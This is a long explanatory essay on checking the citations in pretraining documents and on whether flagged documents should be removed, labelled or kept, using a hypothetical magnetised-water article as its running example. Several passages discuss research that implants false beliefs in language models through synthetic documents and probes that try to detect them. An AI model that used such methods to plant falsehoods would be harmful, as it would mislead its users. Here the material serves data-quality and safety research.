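Checking whether a cited paper has been retracted takes even less work, because software only has to compare the document's references with a list of retracted papers. Crossref, which registers the permanent identifiers (DOIs) of most journal articles, distributes Retraction Watch's list for free. But a match doesn't prove misuse. *A note concerning primary source knowledge* (Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg, 2017) reports that Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper on autism and the MMR vaccine had 2,142 citations in Google Scholar by August 2015. Many of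 those presumably came from authors criticising it, so a curator who rejected every document that cites the paper would lose the rebuttals too.

A list of retractions also misses bad papers that journals have not retracted. Some of these contain "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms, such as "human-made consciousness" for artificial intelligence. Cabanac's *Problematic Paper Screener* describes a tool that scans 130 million publications for these phrases every week and has contributed to more than 1,000 retractions. The tool would not flag a small, weak study written in ordinary English.

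### The claim-source check, step by step

The first step is to extract the claim, because a reference is often meant to support only part of a sentence. Suppose a longer version of the magnetised-water article reads: "Painkillers have side effects, so it matters that patients who drank magnetised water had half as many attacks (B)." He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, have a language model keep only the part that the reference should support and rewrite it with the study as its subject: "The study found that patients who drank magnetised water had half as many attacks." If the sentence makes several claims, the model joins them with "and" so that none is lost. Without this step, the checker might search a trial of magnetised water for evidence about painkillers and reject an accurate citation.

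The second step is to find the source. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) tries arXiv numbers and DOIs first, then searches by title, and uses a general web search only if everything else fails. It found abstracts for 94.9% of 412 cited papers and full texts for 80.8%.

Next, the checker selects the relevant passage. In the system by He and colleagues, a language model reads the whole cited paper and selects up to ten sentences. Because models sometimes paraphrase when they should copy, a separate program matches each selected sentence to one in the paper and discards any without a match. The model found 64% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as relevant when its query was the rewritten claim, compared with 50% when it was the original wording.

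Finally, a classifier compares the claim with the passage. He et al. use three labels: accurate, minor error (the claim goes further than the source) and major error (the source is unrelated, doesn't make the claim, or contradicts it). For reference B, the passage would report the same number of attacks in both groups, so the citation would be a major error.

### How accurate is it?

*Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes SIDE, an early large-scale system for finding Wikipedia references that don't support their sentences. The researchers trained it to score existing references above other pages on similar subjects, assuming that Wikipedia's editors usually choose well. They tested it on a mix of references from Wikipedia's best articles and references that editors had marked as failing. When they selected the lowest-scored references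 until they had found 15% of the failures, about 90% of the selected references were real failures. The other 85% of failures had higher scores, where they are harder to separate from sound references.

SIDE scored each source by its best single passage. Human annotators saw only that passage and sometimes found no evidence for the claim. The researchers re-examined 136 of these cases and found full support elsewhere on the page in 30% and partial support in another 18%. A checker that reads only one passage will therefore reject many good references.

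SourceCheckup checks citations in chatbots' medical answers by splitting each answer into statements and having GPT-4 compare each statement with the answer's sources. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reports that GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other. In one case, a chatbot recommended a starting dose for an older type of defibrillator but cited a source that discussed only the newer type. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that in the 2025 version of the SourceCheckup study, sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models.

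Newer systems for scientific papers give very different results depending on the test. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,453 citations, supplied with the relevant passages. About a third of the citations were correct, and annotators had created most of the errors by deliberately distorting correct citations. The models separated correct from incorrect citations with macro F1 scores between 0.90 and 0.97. (Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.) A study by He and colleagues instead used 1,444 real citations from information science articles. Its best system scored 0.69 on the 144 citations kept for testing, compared with 0.60 for the best system that searched with the original wording.

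Two models took both tests. Qwen-3.6-Plus scored 0.96 on the deliberate errors and 0.63 on the real ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.94 and 0.36. Even when humans had rewritten the claims and selected the evidence, the two models scored only 0.65 and 0.33, so finding the passage was not the main difficulty. The test of real errors used three labels instead of two, which lowers scores, but real errors are probably also subtler. The lower scores are a better guide to how well a model would work for a curator.

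How well a model checks a citation also depends on the kind of error. In the test by Liu and colleagues, models almost always recognised a source with nothing to support the claim (F1 between 0.92 and 0.99). They were poor at identifying claims that were too general (0.28 to 0.53) or that went partly beyond the source (0.19 to 0.43), though they usually noticed that something was wrong. They also tended to correct a wrong name silently before judging the sentence, and so missed the error.

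A citation can misuse a source subtly by presenting a description as advice. A survey of 220 papers found that researchers had held anywhere from 1 to 96 focus groups, with a median of 5, and later authors cited it as recommending a number. Liu and colleagues report that the survey team found this kind of error in 50.7% of 205 articles that cited the survey.

Models also differ in the kind of mistake they make. When Sadeghi and colleagues showed models only an abstract, GPT-5.4 labelled 33% of the supported claims as lacking enough information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, labelling 34% of the claims that lacked enough information as supported. This second mistake is worse for a curator looking for laundered citations, because it leaves them undetected. The final system uses GPT-5.4, the more cautious model, to read abstracts and sends uncertain cases to a second model, which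 reads passages from the full text. It reached a micro-F1 (here the same as accuracy) of 86.7%, but on only 91 claims, and GPT-3.5 had written the contradicted ones by negating real sentences.

### Missing evidence and long chains

To find omitted evidence, a checker has to start from the document's main claim and search for all the studies that tested it. If there are *n* such studies, *s* of them favourable, and the document cites *k*, the probability that a random choice would include only favourable ones is

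$$P=\binom{s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

In Greenberg's case, four data papers supported the belief about β amyloid and six weakened it. Someone choosing four of these ten at random would pick exactly the supportive ones 1 time in 210. The magnetised-water article cites one favourable study out of four, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time. For a short document, the count is weak evidence of selective citation. A curator can learn more by comparing what the omitted studies found and how large they were.

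In a chain check, the curator looks up the claim in the cited work. The check ends if that work reports its own data. If it cites another work instead, the curator checks that one next. The chain from Reference F leads in three steps to a handbook without data. But if every work cites three others for the claim, a chain of four steps involves 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 works, so a curator would usually follow a few paths chosen at random. The work at the end of a chain can also provide less evidence than its many citations suggest. He and colleagues mention a 1980 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that many later authors cited as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction.

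### Purpose and networks

A curator can save money by checking only the citations that matter, and software can help find them by classifying each citation's purpose from the words around it. "Using the method of (3)" refers to a tool, "unlike (4)" signals disagreement, and "a trial showed (5)" offers evidence. In the magnetised-water article, such a classifier should label A as background and B to E as evidence. It would also help separate authors who rely on a retracted paper from those who criticise it. A citation's purpose is not always clear, because authors cite for many reasons at once. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking manuscripts, notes that references also serve to persuade readers and that some authors cite works they have not read.

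Software can map which documents cite which and find patterns that no single document shows and that would be unlikely by chance. If a group of websites publishes 1% of the pages on migraine but 60% of its references point to its own members, they cite each other 60 times as often as their size would predict. Another pattern is an invented reference that spreads. *sciwrite-lint* mentions one that appeared in 16 independent papers. Laundered citations form a one-way pattern, in which fringe pages cite mainstream journals that never cite them back, but school essays and news reports show the same pattern.

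Anomalies can also have innocent causes. Liu and colleagues describe a paper on moth mating that thousands of unrelated studies appeared to cite, including one on electronic devices. The cause was a fault in the system that resolves DOIs. A lack of citations is also an unreliable warning sign. Collins and colleagues found that about 11% of published papers in theoretical high-energy physics had no citations except from their own authors. Network patterns are therefore more useful for choosing which texts to check than for rejecting them.

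### What style alone reveals

arXiv has screened papers by their language for years. Its first filter counts technical words and compares them with the usual vocabulary of each subject. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded the server, built it to sort papers into categories, and noticed that those it could not place were often fringe papers. The second filter ignores the subject and counts very common words such as "and" or "that". As Ginsparg explains in *Automating the Horae* (2016), people with the same scientific training use such words in similar proportions, and outsiders don't.

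In the year to July 2015, arXiv rejected 537 of 55,667 physics submissions, and its filters had flagged 88% of the rejected papers they could process, according to Collins and colleagues. That figure measures agreement with arXiv's moderators, and some agreement is expected because the filters learn partly from the moderators' decisions. Collins and colleagues do not report what share of acceptable papers the filters wrongly flagged.

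Collins and colleagues then tested the filters on papers by trained physicists that experts no longer took seriously. One was a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, whose claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost credibility around 1975. Collins could find nobody in the field who had read it, but the filters did not flag it. They also did not flag a 1989 paper whose reported signals would have required an exploding star to convert 2,400 times the Sun's mass into energy.

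A style filter catches authors who lack scientific training but is likely to miss those most able to produce a convincing reference list. Language models now let anyone write in a professional style. Data & Society reports that Ginsparg is working on new detectors for features such as text density and the bullet-point structure common in model output.

### The magnetised-water article in the sequence

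Suppose every check works perfectly.

| Reference | Result | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Passes all five checks, but the purpose classifier labels it background | Migraine is a common cause of disability |
| B | Fails the claim-source check | Nothing |
| C | Fails only the search for omitted evidence | 24 patients reported relief, but three larger trials showed no effect |
| D | Fails the retraction check | Nothing |
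| E | Fails the existence check | Nothing |
| F | Fails only when the checker follows the chain | Nothing |

A curator who stopped after the claim-source check would still count A, C and F as sound, which is half of the references. That score would look mediocre rather than terrible, and a fringe author who avoided crude errors could score much better. The headline claim has no reference, so a system that checks only sentences with references never tests it. The checker has to extract that claim separately and ask which of A, C and F support it, and in this example only C does.

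### What a million documents would cost

Checking one citation costs 1.1 to 1.2 cents, according to He and colleagues, and about 1 cent of that pays for a model to read the cited paper. The estimates below use their cheaper language-model option, at 1.14 cents per citation. They are for a hypothetical set of a million documents with 20 citations each, spread evenly over 20,000 websites. Looking up references and retractions adds little to the cost if the curator downloads the databases.

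| Plan | Citations checked | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every citation, full text | 20 million | $228,000 |
| Every citation, abstract first | 20 million | $96,000 |
| Three central citations per document, full text | 3 million | $34,000 |
| Three central citations, sampled by website | 690,000 | $7,800 |

The second plan assumes that abstracts settle 67% of cases, as they did for Sadeghi and colleagues. The plan may be less accurate, because in tests by He and colleagues, classifiers did much worse with abstracts than with well-chosen passages.

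The last plan starts with ten documents from each website, or 30 central citations. Suppose that 1% of websites are bad, that 40% of citations on a bad website fail the check, and that 15% fail on an ordinary one, including the checker's own mistakes. Flagging websites with nine or more failures would catch 91% of the bad ones and 2.8% of the ordinary ones. The curator would then check the remaining documents from about 730 flagged websites, roughly three-quarters of them ordinary. Sampling is less reliable than these figures suggest, because an author who misuses one source may well misuse others, so the 30 results are not independent. Sampling by website also works poorly for blog platforms and preprint servers, where one address hosts thousands of unrelated authors, so the curator should sample those by author.

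Searching for omitted evidence costs more. If it involves reading 20 studies at the same price, it adds 23 cents per document, or about $8,000 for the 36,500 documents on flagged websites. Human labour would cost far more, because an expert who spent ten minutes on each of those documents would need about 6,000 hours.

Whether a curator can afford to check a whole corpus depends on the savings from sampling. If FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens were in documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a tenth of those documents had references, checking every citation would cost about $30 million and checking a sample would cost about $1 million.

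### Minority views and paywalls

Such checks could punish scientists who disagree with the majority and turn out to be right. arXiv's screening shows that this worry is reasonable. Nautilus reported on two physics students in Geneva who argued in a paper that nothing can fall into a black hole. arXiv's filters flagged the paper and a moderator rejected it, but a peer-reviewed journal later published it. The students' professor, Nicolas Gisin, found the calculations clear, while Ginsparg thought the work contained elementary errors.

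A curator can compare the claim with what the cited source reports, rather than with expert opinion. Dissenters can pass this check as well as anyone, because it only requires them to report their sources accurately. In the early 1980s, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, found curved bacteria in the stomachs of most of the ulcer patients they examined and suspected that these were the cause. Many specialists rejected the idea, but it proved right, and the two received a Nobel Prize in 2005. A filter that tested agreement with expert opinion in 1985 would have removed articles in favour of their theory. A claim-source check would have passed the sentence "Warren and Marshall found bacteria in most ulcer patients". It would have failed "Warren and Marshall proved that antibiotics cure ulcers" if that sentence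 cited the same early study. Antibiotics do cure most ulcers caused by the bacteria, but the study had not tested a cure.

Searching for omitted evidence is less neutral, because most published evidence may favour the majority view. To be fair, a curator should check only whether the document mentions the main contrary results, not which side it takes.

A document can cite its sources accurately and still mislead if specialists no longer believe those sources. In 1999, South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki urged members of parliament to read scientific literature on the internet that described the HIV drug AZT as dangerous. The papers were real, and some came from former leaders of the field, but specialists no longer believed them. Collins and colleagues repeat an estimate that the resulting policy led to 10,000 avoidable deaths. A document that quoted those papers accurately would have passed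 the claim-source check, and only a search for the contrary evidence could have exposed the problem.

The other objection is that software can't read every source. Sadeghi and colleagues couldn't get the full text of almost a fifth of the papers they looked for, and had to rely on abstracts for most of those. Their papers came from an existing scientific dataset, so coverage of books, old journals and archives would be worse. No such system could have checked Irving's archival footnotes. Counting unread sources as failures would penalize historians most, while counting them as successes would let fringe authors pass by citing works that nobody can open. The curator should record these citations as unchecked and report how many there are. If a document's central claim rests entirely on unchecked sources, the curator should report that it is unknown whether its citations are sound.

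### A benchmark of paired documents

To test these methods fairly, researchers would need pairs of documents that differ only in whether the references support the claims. Liu and colleagues' correct and distorted sentences come close, but they are single sentences, and the distortion changes the claim rather than the reference. For training data, it would be better to keep the text the same and change the reference. One version of an article would cite a trial that supports its claim, and the other would cite a real trial on the same subject, from a similar journal and year, that doesn't. Other pairs would replace the good reference with an invented one, a retracted one, or a review whose chain of citations never leads to data. To test for omission, researchers would keep the whole article the same and vary whether the other studies available to the checker include contrary trials.

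The claims should include mainstream, minority and fringe ones, each with both good and bad references. Otherwise a system could score well just by recognising unpopular claims. Some claim-reference pairs could come from historical disputes, such as the one over what causes ulcers, and use only the papers available at the time.

If *s*(*x*) is the score that a system gives a document, and each of *N* pairs consists of a supported version *x*<sup>+</sup> and an unsupported version *x*<sup>−</sup>, then

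$$\text{pair accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[s(x_i^+)>s(x_i^-)\bigr]$$

with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50%. With 400 pairs the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a score of 55% would be barely distinguishable from chance.

Researchers should first run a system that sees the documents but not the cited works. It ought to score close to 50%. If it does much better, the altered references contain a clue, such as an unusual journal, and the pairs need to be fixed. The benchmark should also include a separate set of real errors, like those that He and colleagues collected, because systems that do well on deliberate errors can do badly on real ones.

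## Should suspect documents be removed, labelled or kept?

Many of the documents these checks flag will be false positives. In the sampling example, about three-quarters of the flagged websites were ordinary. A curator can delete the flagged documents, keep them as they are, or keep them with a label. Researchers have tested versions of all three policies, but on hazardous biology, general web text and invented biographies rather than on laundered citations.

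### Removing a topic

The best evidence for removal comes from a subject that developers want the model to know nothing about. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien (not the O'Brien who tested human readers), Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier could check the rest, using less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest filter used no classifier and removed all the remaining 8.4%, including plenty of harmless biology.

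The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. When the models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance on the hazardous material. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The filtered models also resisted relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject, more than ten times as much as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after pretraining.

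But the filtered models could still use the information when they read it. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the right paper's abstract, and the filtered models did well when given those abstracts. A filtered model could still find the magnetised-water article through a web search, and it would have less reason to doubt the article if the filter had also removed the rebuttals.

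### Forgetting a fact and correcting a belief

The biology experiment was a success if the model had no answer. For magnetised water, the curator wants the model to answer that the water doesn't cure migraine. Deleting fringe articles produces that answer only if enough text supporting it remains.

An appendix to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* gives a simple formula for when a filter helps. It assumes that a large, well-trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text. Let *P* be the share of that text with the right answer before filtering, *k*<sub>F</sub> the share of false text that the filter keeps, and *k*<sub>T</sub> the share of true text that it keeps. The filter then reduces the log loss on the right answer by

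$$-\ln\!\left(P+(1-P)\,\frac{k_F}{k_T}\right)$$

Filtering raises the probability of the right answer only if the filter keeps a smaller share of the false text than of the true text. In the earlier example, 22 of the 40 medical summaries claim the cure, so the probability of the right answer is *P* = 0.45. A filter that keeps 11% of the false summaries and 95% of the true ones raises it to 0.88. But a keyword filter can lower it if fringe papers have started to use the term "structured water" while their critics still use the old name. If the filter keeps half of the false summaries and a tenth of the true ones, the probability falls to 0.14.

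O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the biology documents to contain false information, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess well on the tests, and that errors introduced into one document at a time don't add up to a coherent false belief. The second explanation fits the finding by Slocum's team that false documents are more effective when they agree with each other.

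### Keeping everything

The best-known argument against filtering comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of several sizes on each, often repeating the text many times. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. In models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions, including one that kept only 2.1% of the tokens. Adding documents with their words in random order also improved the larger models.

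The researchers estimate that a model would need about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations before 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl became better training data than a standard filtered version. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs, and ten times one forecast for 2030. They still expect filtering to matter when computing power is limited.

Other studies support looser filters as computation grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best share of documents to keep grew in proportion to *C*<sup>0.14</sup> for one corpus and *C*<sup>0.25</sup> for another, where *C* is the amount of computation. A developer with a hundred times as much computation should therefore keep about two or three times as many documents. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reported that filtering helped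 models trained on images and captions when computation was scarce but hurt them when it was plentiful.

The Stanford study mainly measured how well the models predicted ordinary web pages, educational pages and synthetic documents. It also tested them on three easy benchmarks about everyday physics, school science and social situations. It did not measure truthfulness, and on its main measure, predicting a false cure that many web pages assert counts as success.

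Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that some false text would probably harm a model. They expect a model trained on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn the wrong capital, and they say that non-factual text could also be dangerous if it looks identical to high-quality text. But they argue that Common Crawl contains little such text. To test this, they searched it for documents related to benchmark questions and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. On average, they found 2.80 supporting and 0.23 contradicting documents per question in medical genetics, and 2.03 and 0.14 in astronomy. These exam questions have settled answers, however, so the results may not apply to fringe remedies that few researchers have discussed.

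They explain the models' resilience by proposing that a large model can process bad text separately from good text, and they prove this for a simple linear model in which the two kinds of input are perfectly distinguishable. Laundered citations might be an exception, because a fringe article that imitates honest work is hard to distinguish from it. In their own results, the shuffled documents lowered the average loss, but the advantage disappeared on the first token of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the words will be in order. With a well-written fringe article, the uncertainty may last until the end.

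Another argument for keeping bad text is that a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Some earlier studies found that models trained without toxic text were harder to make safe in certain respects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this applies to tendencies, such as being rude, but not to precise facts found in a small number of documents. By that reasoning, a curator can remove the belief that magnetised water cures migraine. But the habit of citing papers for things they don't report is a tendency, and it is too common in medical articles for a filter to remove. A model might learn to recognise the habit better from both good and bad examples, ideally labelled.

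### Putting the source before the text

A label adds information that a fringe writer doesn't control. The simplest label is the web address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text during the first 90% of training. They left the addresses out of the last 10% because models trained only with addresses did badly without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A model trained without addresses needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average.

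On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the addresses raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. The ordinary model trained on more text scored 37.8%, so the improvement may have little to do with the source information. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Addresses were useful after training too. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the address of a trivia website came before the question, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model had apparently learned to associate each kind of address with a certain sort of text. But when Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string during training, the average benchmark score stayed the same. They conclude that addresses help mainly by showing the model which documents belong together.

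The effect for the magnetised-water article would therefore depend on where it appears. The address of a miracle-cure website would group it with other unreliable pages, while on a preprint server it would share an address with thousands of honest papers.

An extreme case shows how much labels can help a model ignore useless text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk: biographies of 100 million people who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. The junk reduced the useful knowledge stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful document cut that reduction to a factor of two. With the token and 300 appearances per person, the models stored as much as they had with 100 appearances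 and no junk.

The models learned on their own that the token marked useful text. The junk did not contradict the useful biographies, so the experiment shows that labels help a model prioritise what to learn, but not that they help it resolve conflicting claims. When the junk repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did not harm the learning of useful knowledge, even without a label. This offers little reassurance about fringe claims, because a model will learn a claim repeated that often.

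Labels don't always help. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels, such as a web address or a fine-grained quality score, made training more efficient, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference. A curator might therefore do better to record the share of a document's central citations that passed the check than to label it "good" or "bad". *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial languages, that models trained with labels became worse at working out a text's hidden properties from a short passage. If the same happens with real text, a model trained with citation labels could be worse at judging a short, unlabelled article that a user pastes in.

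Labels can also help a model name its sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 artificial documents an identifier and continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on them. They then used examples from half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and cite the right document, and tested it on the other half. When the identifier appeared after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. Placing the identifier only once, at the beginning or end, gave poor results unless the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

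This method has practical drawbacks. Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer, and the researchers also had to include several versions of each document with its sentences in a different order. A correct citation also doesn't make the answer true. A model trained this way might correctly cite the magnetised-water article as its source for the cure. The user could at least look up the article, and if a journal later retracted it, the developer could search for answers that rely on it.

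### Text marked as false

A label can also be a plain warning. But the experiments by Slocum and colleagues showed that warnings do little to weaken belief in plausible claims, and respectable references usually accompany claims of that kind.

Their standard training method used another kind of label, the same short marker at the start of every false document. The researchers also mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages without the marker. Without these steps, the model mentioned the false claim in answers to unrelated questions. With both steps, it did so less often but still treated most of the claims as true. A marker may therefore help a model learn when a claim is relevant without leading it to treat the claim as false, although the experiment doesn't separate the marker's effect from that of the web pages.

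The warnings may have failed because the model had no way to learn what they implied. Unlike the random tags described earlier, they came with no other training text that showed whether the marked statements were true. A pretraining corpus might contain such text, in the form of marked fringe articles and unmarked rebuttals of their claims. To test this, researchers could train one model on such a corpus and another on the same text with the warnings assigned at random, then compare the probabilities the two models assign to new claims that carry a warning but have no rebuttal.

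A curator could also insert a correction next to the claim. After the sentence about the hospital trial, a note could read: "The cited trial found the same number of attacks in both groups." Unlike a general warning, this gives the model a true statement to learn. The claim-source check has already found the relevant passage, so writing the note would add little work. In Slocum's results, listing the false parts of a document did not help much either, which is a reason for caution. But a list of errors differs from a statement of what the source found, and none of the experiments described here tested such notes.

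### Selection by the model's own judgement

All these policies depend on someone outside the model deciding which documents are suspect. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested whether a model could choose its own training text. The researchers had three chat models with about 7 billion parameters write about people, the plots of books and films, and medical terms. They split the texts into single claims and compared two ways of selecting them. One kept the claims that a matching Wikipedia article supported. The other used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They then fine-tuned each model on the selected claims and tested it on new subjects.

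The table shows the share of claims in the answers of one model, Mistral-7B, that Wikipedia supported.

| Fine-tuning text | Biographies | Medical terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia articles | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Model's own text, random claims | 53.4% | 41.1% |
| Model's own text, claims supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's own text, claims the probe accepted | 76.6% | 68.8% |

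The probe gave the best result even though the claims it selected were less accurate than those checked against Wikipedia. The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, even true ones, makes a model more likely to generate statements about things it hasn't learned. The probe tends to keep claims that are familiar to the model. Consistent with this explanation, the benefit was generally greatest for people and terms that are rare on the web.

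Some of the improvement came from the model making fewer claims. In the biographies, the average number of claims per answer fell from 63.1 to 10.5, and the model declined to answer 29.3% of the time, up from 1.2%. Keeping random claims also raised accuracy, because it taught the model to write shorter answers. But the gain was much smaller than with the probe, so the choice of claims also mattered.

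The method is unlikely to work for claims the model already gets wrong. If a model has learned that magnetised water cures migraine, the probe will probably classify that claim as true and the correction as false. Slocum and colleagues found evidence for this when they used similar probes to examine false beliefs they had implanted. Many of those beliefs looked like genuine knowledge inside the model, and only the ones that contradicted basic facts about the world stood out. A probe could therefore catch an inverse cube law of gravity but miss a plausible medical falsehood.

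The model's assessment was not fully independent either, because the researchers trained the probe on claims they had checked against Wikipedia. They also acknowledge that the method requires a model that has already learned something about the subject. It works for fine-tuning, where the aim is to get a model to reliably express what it has learned. For pretraining, developers would have to use an older model to select the text, and the new model could inherit its mistakes. It would be safer to compare the probe's result with that of the claim-source check and have a person examine any claims where the two differ.

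### The magnetised-water article under each policy

The table shows how these policies would apply to the article if the corpus also contained the report of the hospital trial and a few rebuttals. The entries are inferred from the experiments above, not measured.

| Policy | What the model learns about the cure | About the cited journals | About the dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the article | That it doesn't work, if the rebuttals stay | Only what their own papers report | That critics reject the claim |
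| Remove the whole topic | Nothing directly, so it has to guess | Nothing about magnetised water | Nothing |
| Keep it unmarked | Confidence depends on how many texts support each side | Apparent support for the cure, alongside the real result | That texts disagree, but not which cite fairly |
| Add the web address | Perhaps less belief if the website has a poor record | Much the same as when unmarked | Which websites take which side |
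| Add a warning | Perhaps slightly less belief | That something may be wrong with the citations | That someone has doubts about the article |
| Add a correction | The real result of the trial next to the false one | What the cited trial found | Where the article and its source differ |
| Use the model's own judgement | Whatever the selecting model already believed | No reliable correction | Possibly only one side |

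Removing the article and keeping its critics looks best on the first column alone, but it would leave the model with only the opponents' descriptions of the fringe argument. The model might then be unable to identify the six references when a user pastes in the article, or to explain what is wrong with each one. Including the article with corrections would teach the model more, but it might also learn the false claim.

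The policies also differ in how much harm a mistake does. Suppose the software misreads a 1985 paper about bacteria and ulcers and wrongly flags its citations. If the curator deletes the paper, the new model can't learn from it, and restoring it in a later corpus won't help models already trained. If the curator adds a web address, nothing false enters the corpus. An incorrect note would be worse, because it would add a false statement about a real source.

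A curator could delete only documents whose main claim depends on citations that clearly fail verification, along with the many copies that make the claim seem more widely supported than it is. Documents with uncertain results could stay, with their web addresses attached. Correction notes would make most sense for influential articles that users are likely to ask about, where a person can check the wording of each note. Rebuttals should stay under every policy, so the curator would need to make sure the filter isn't removing them.
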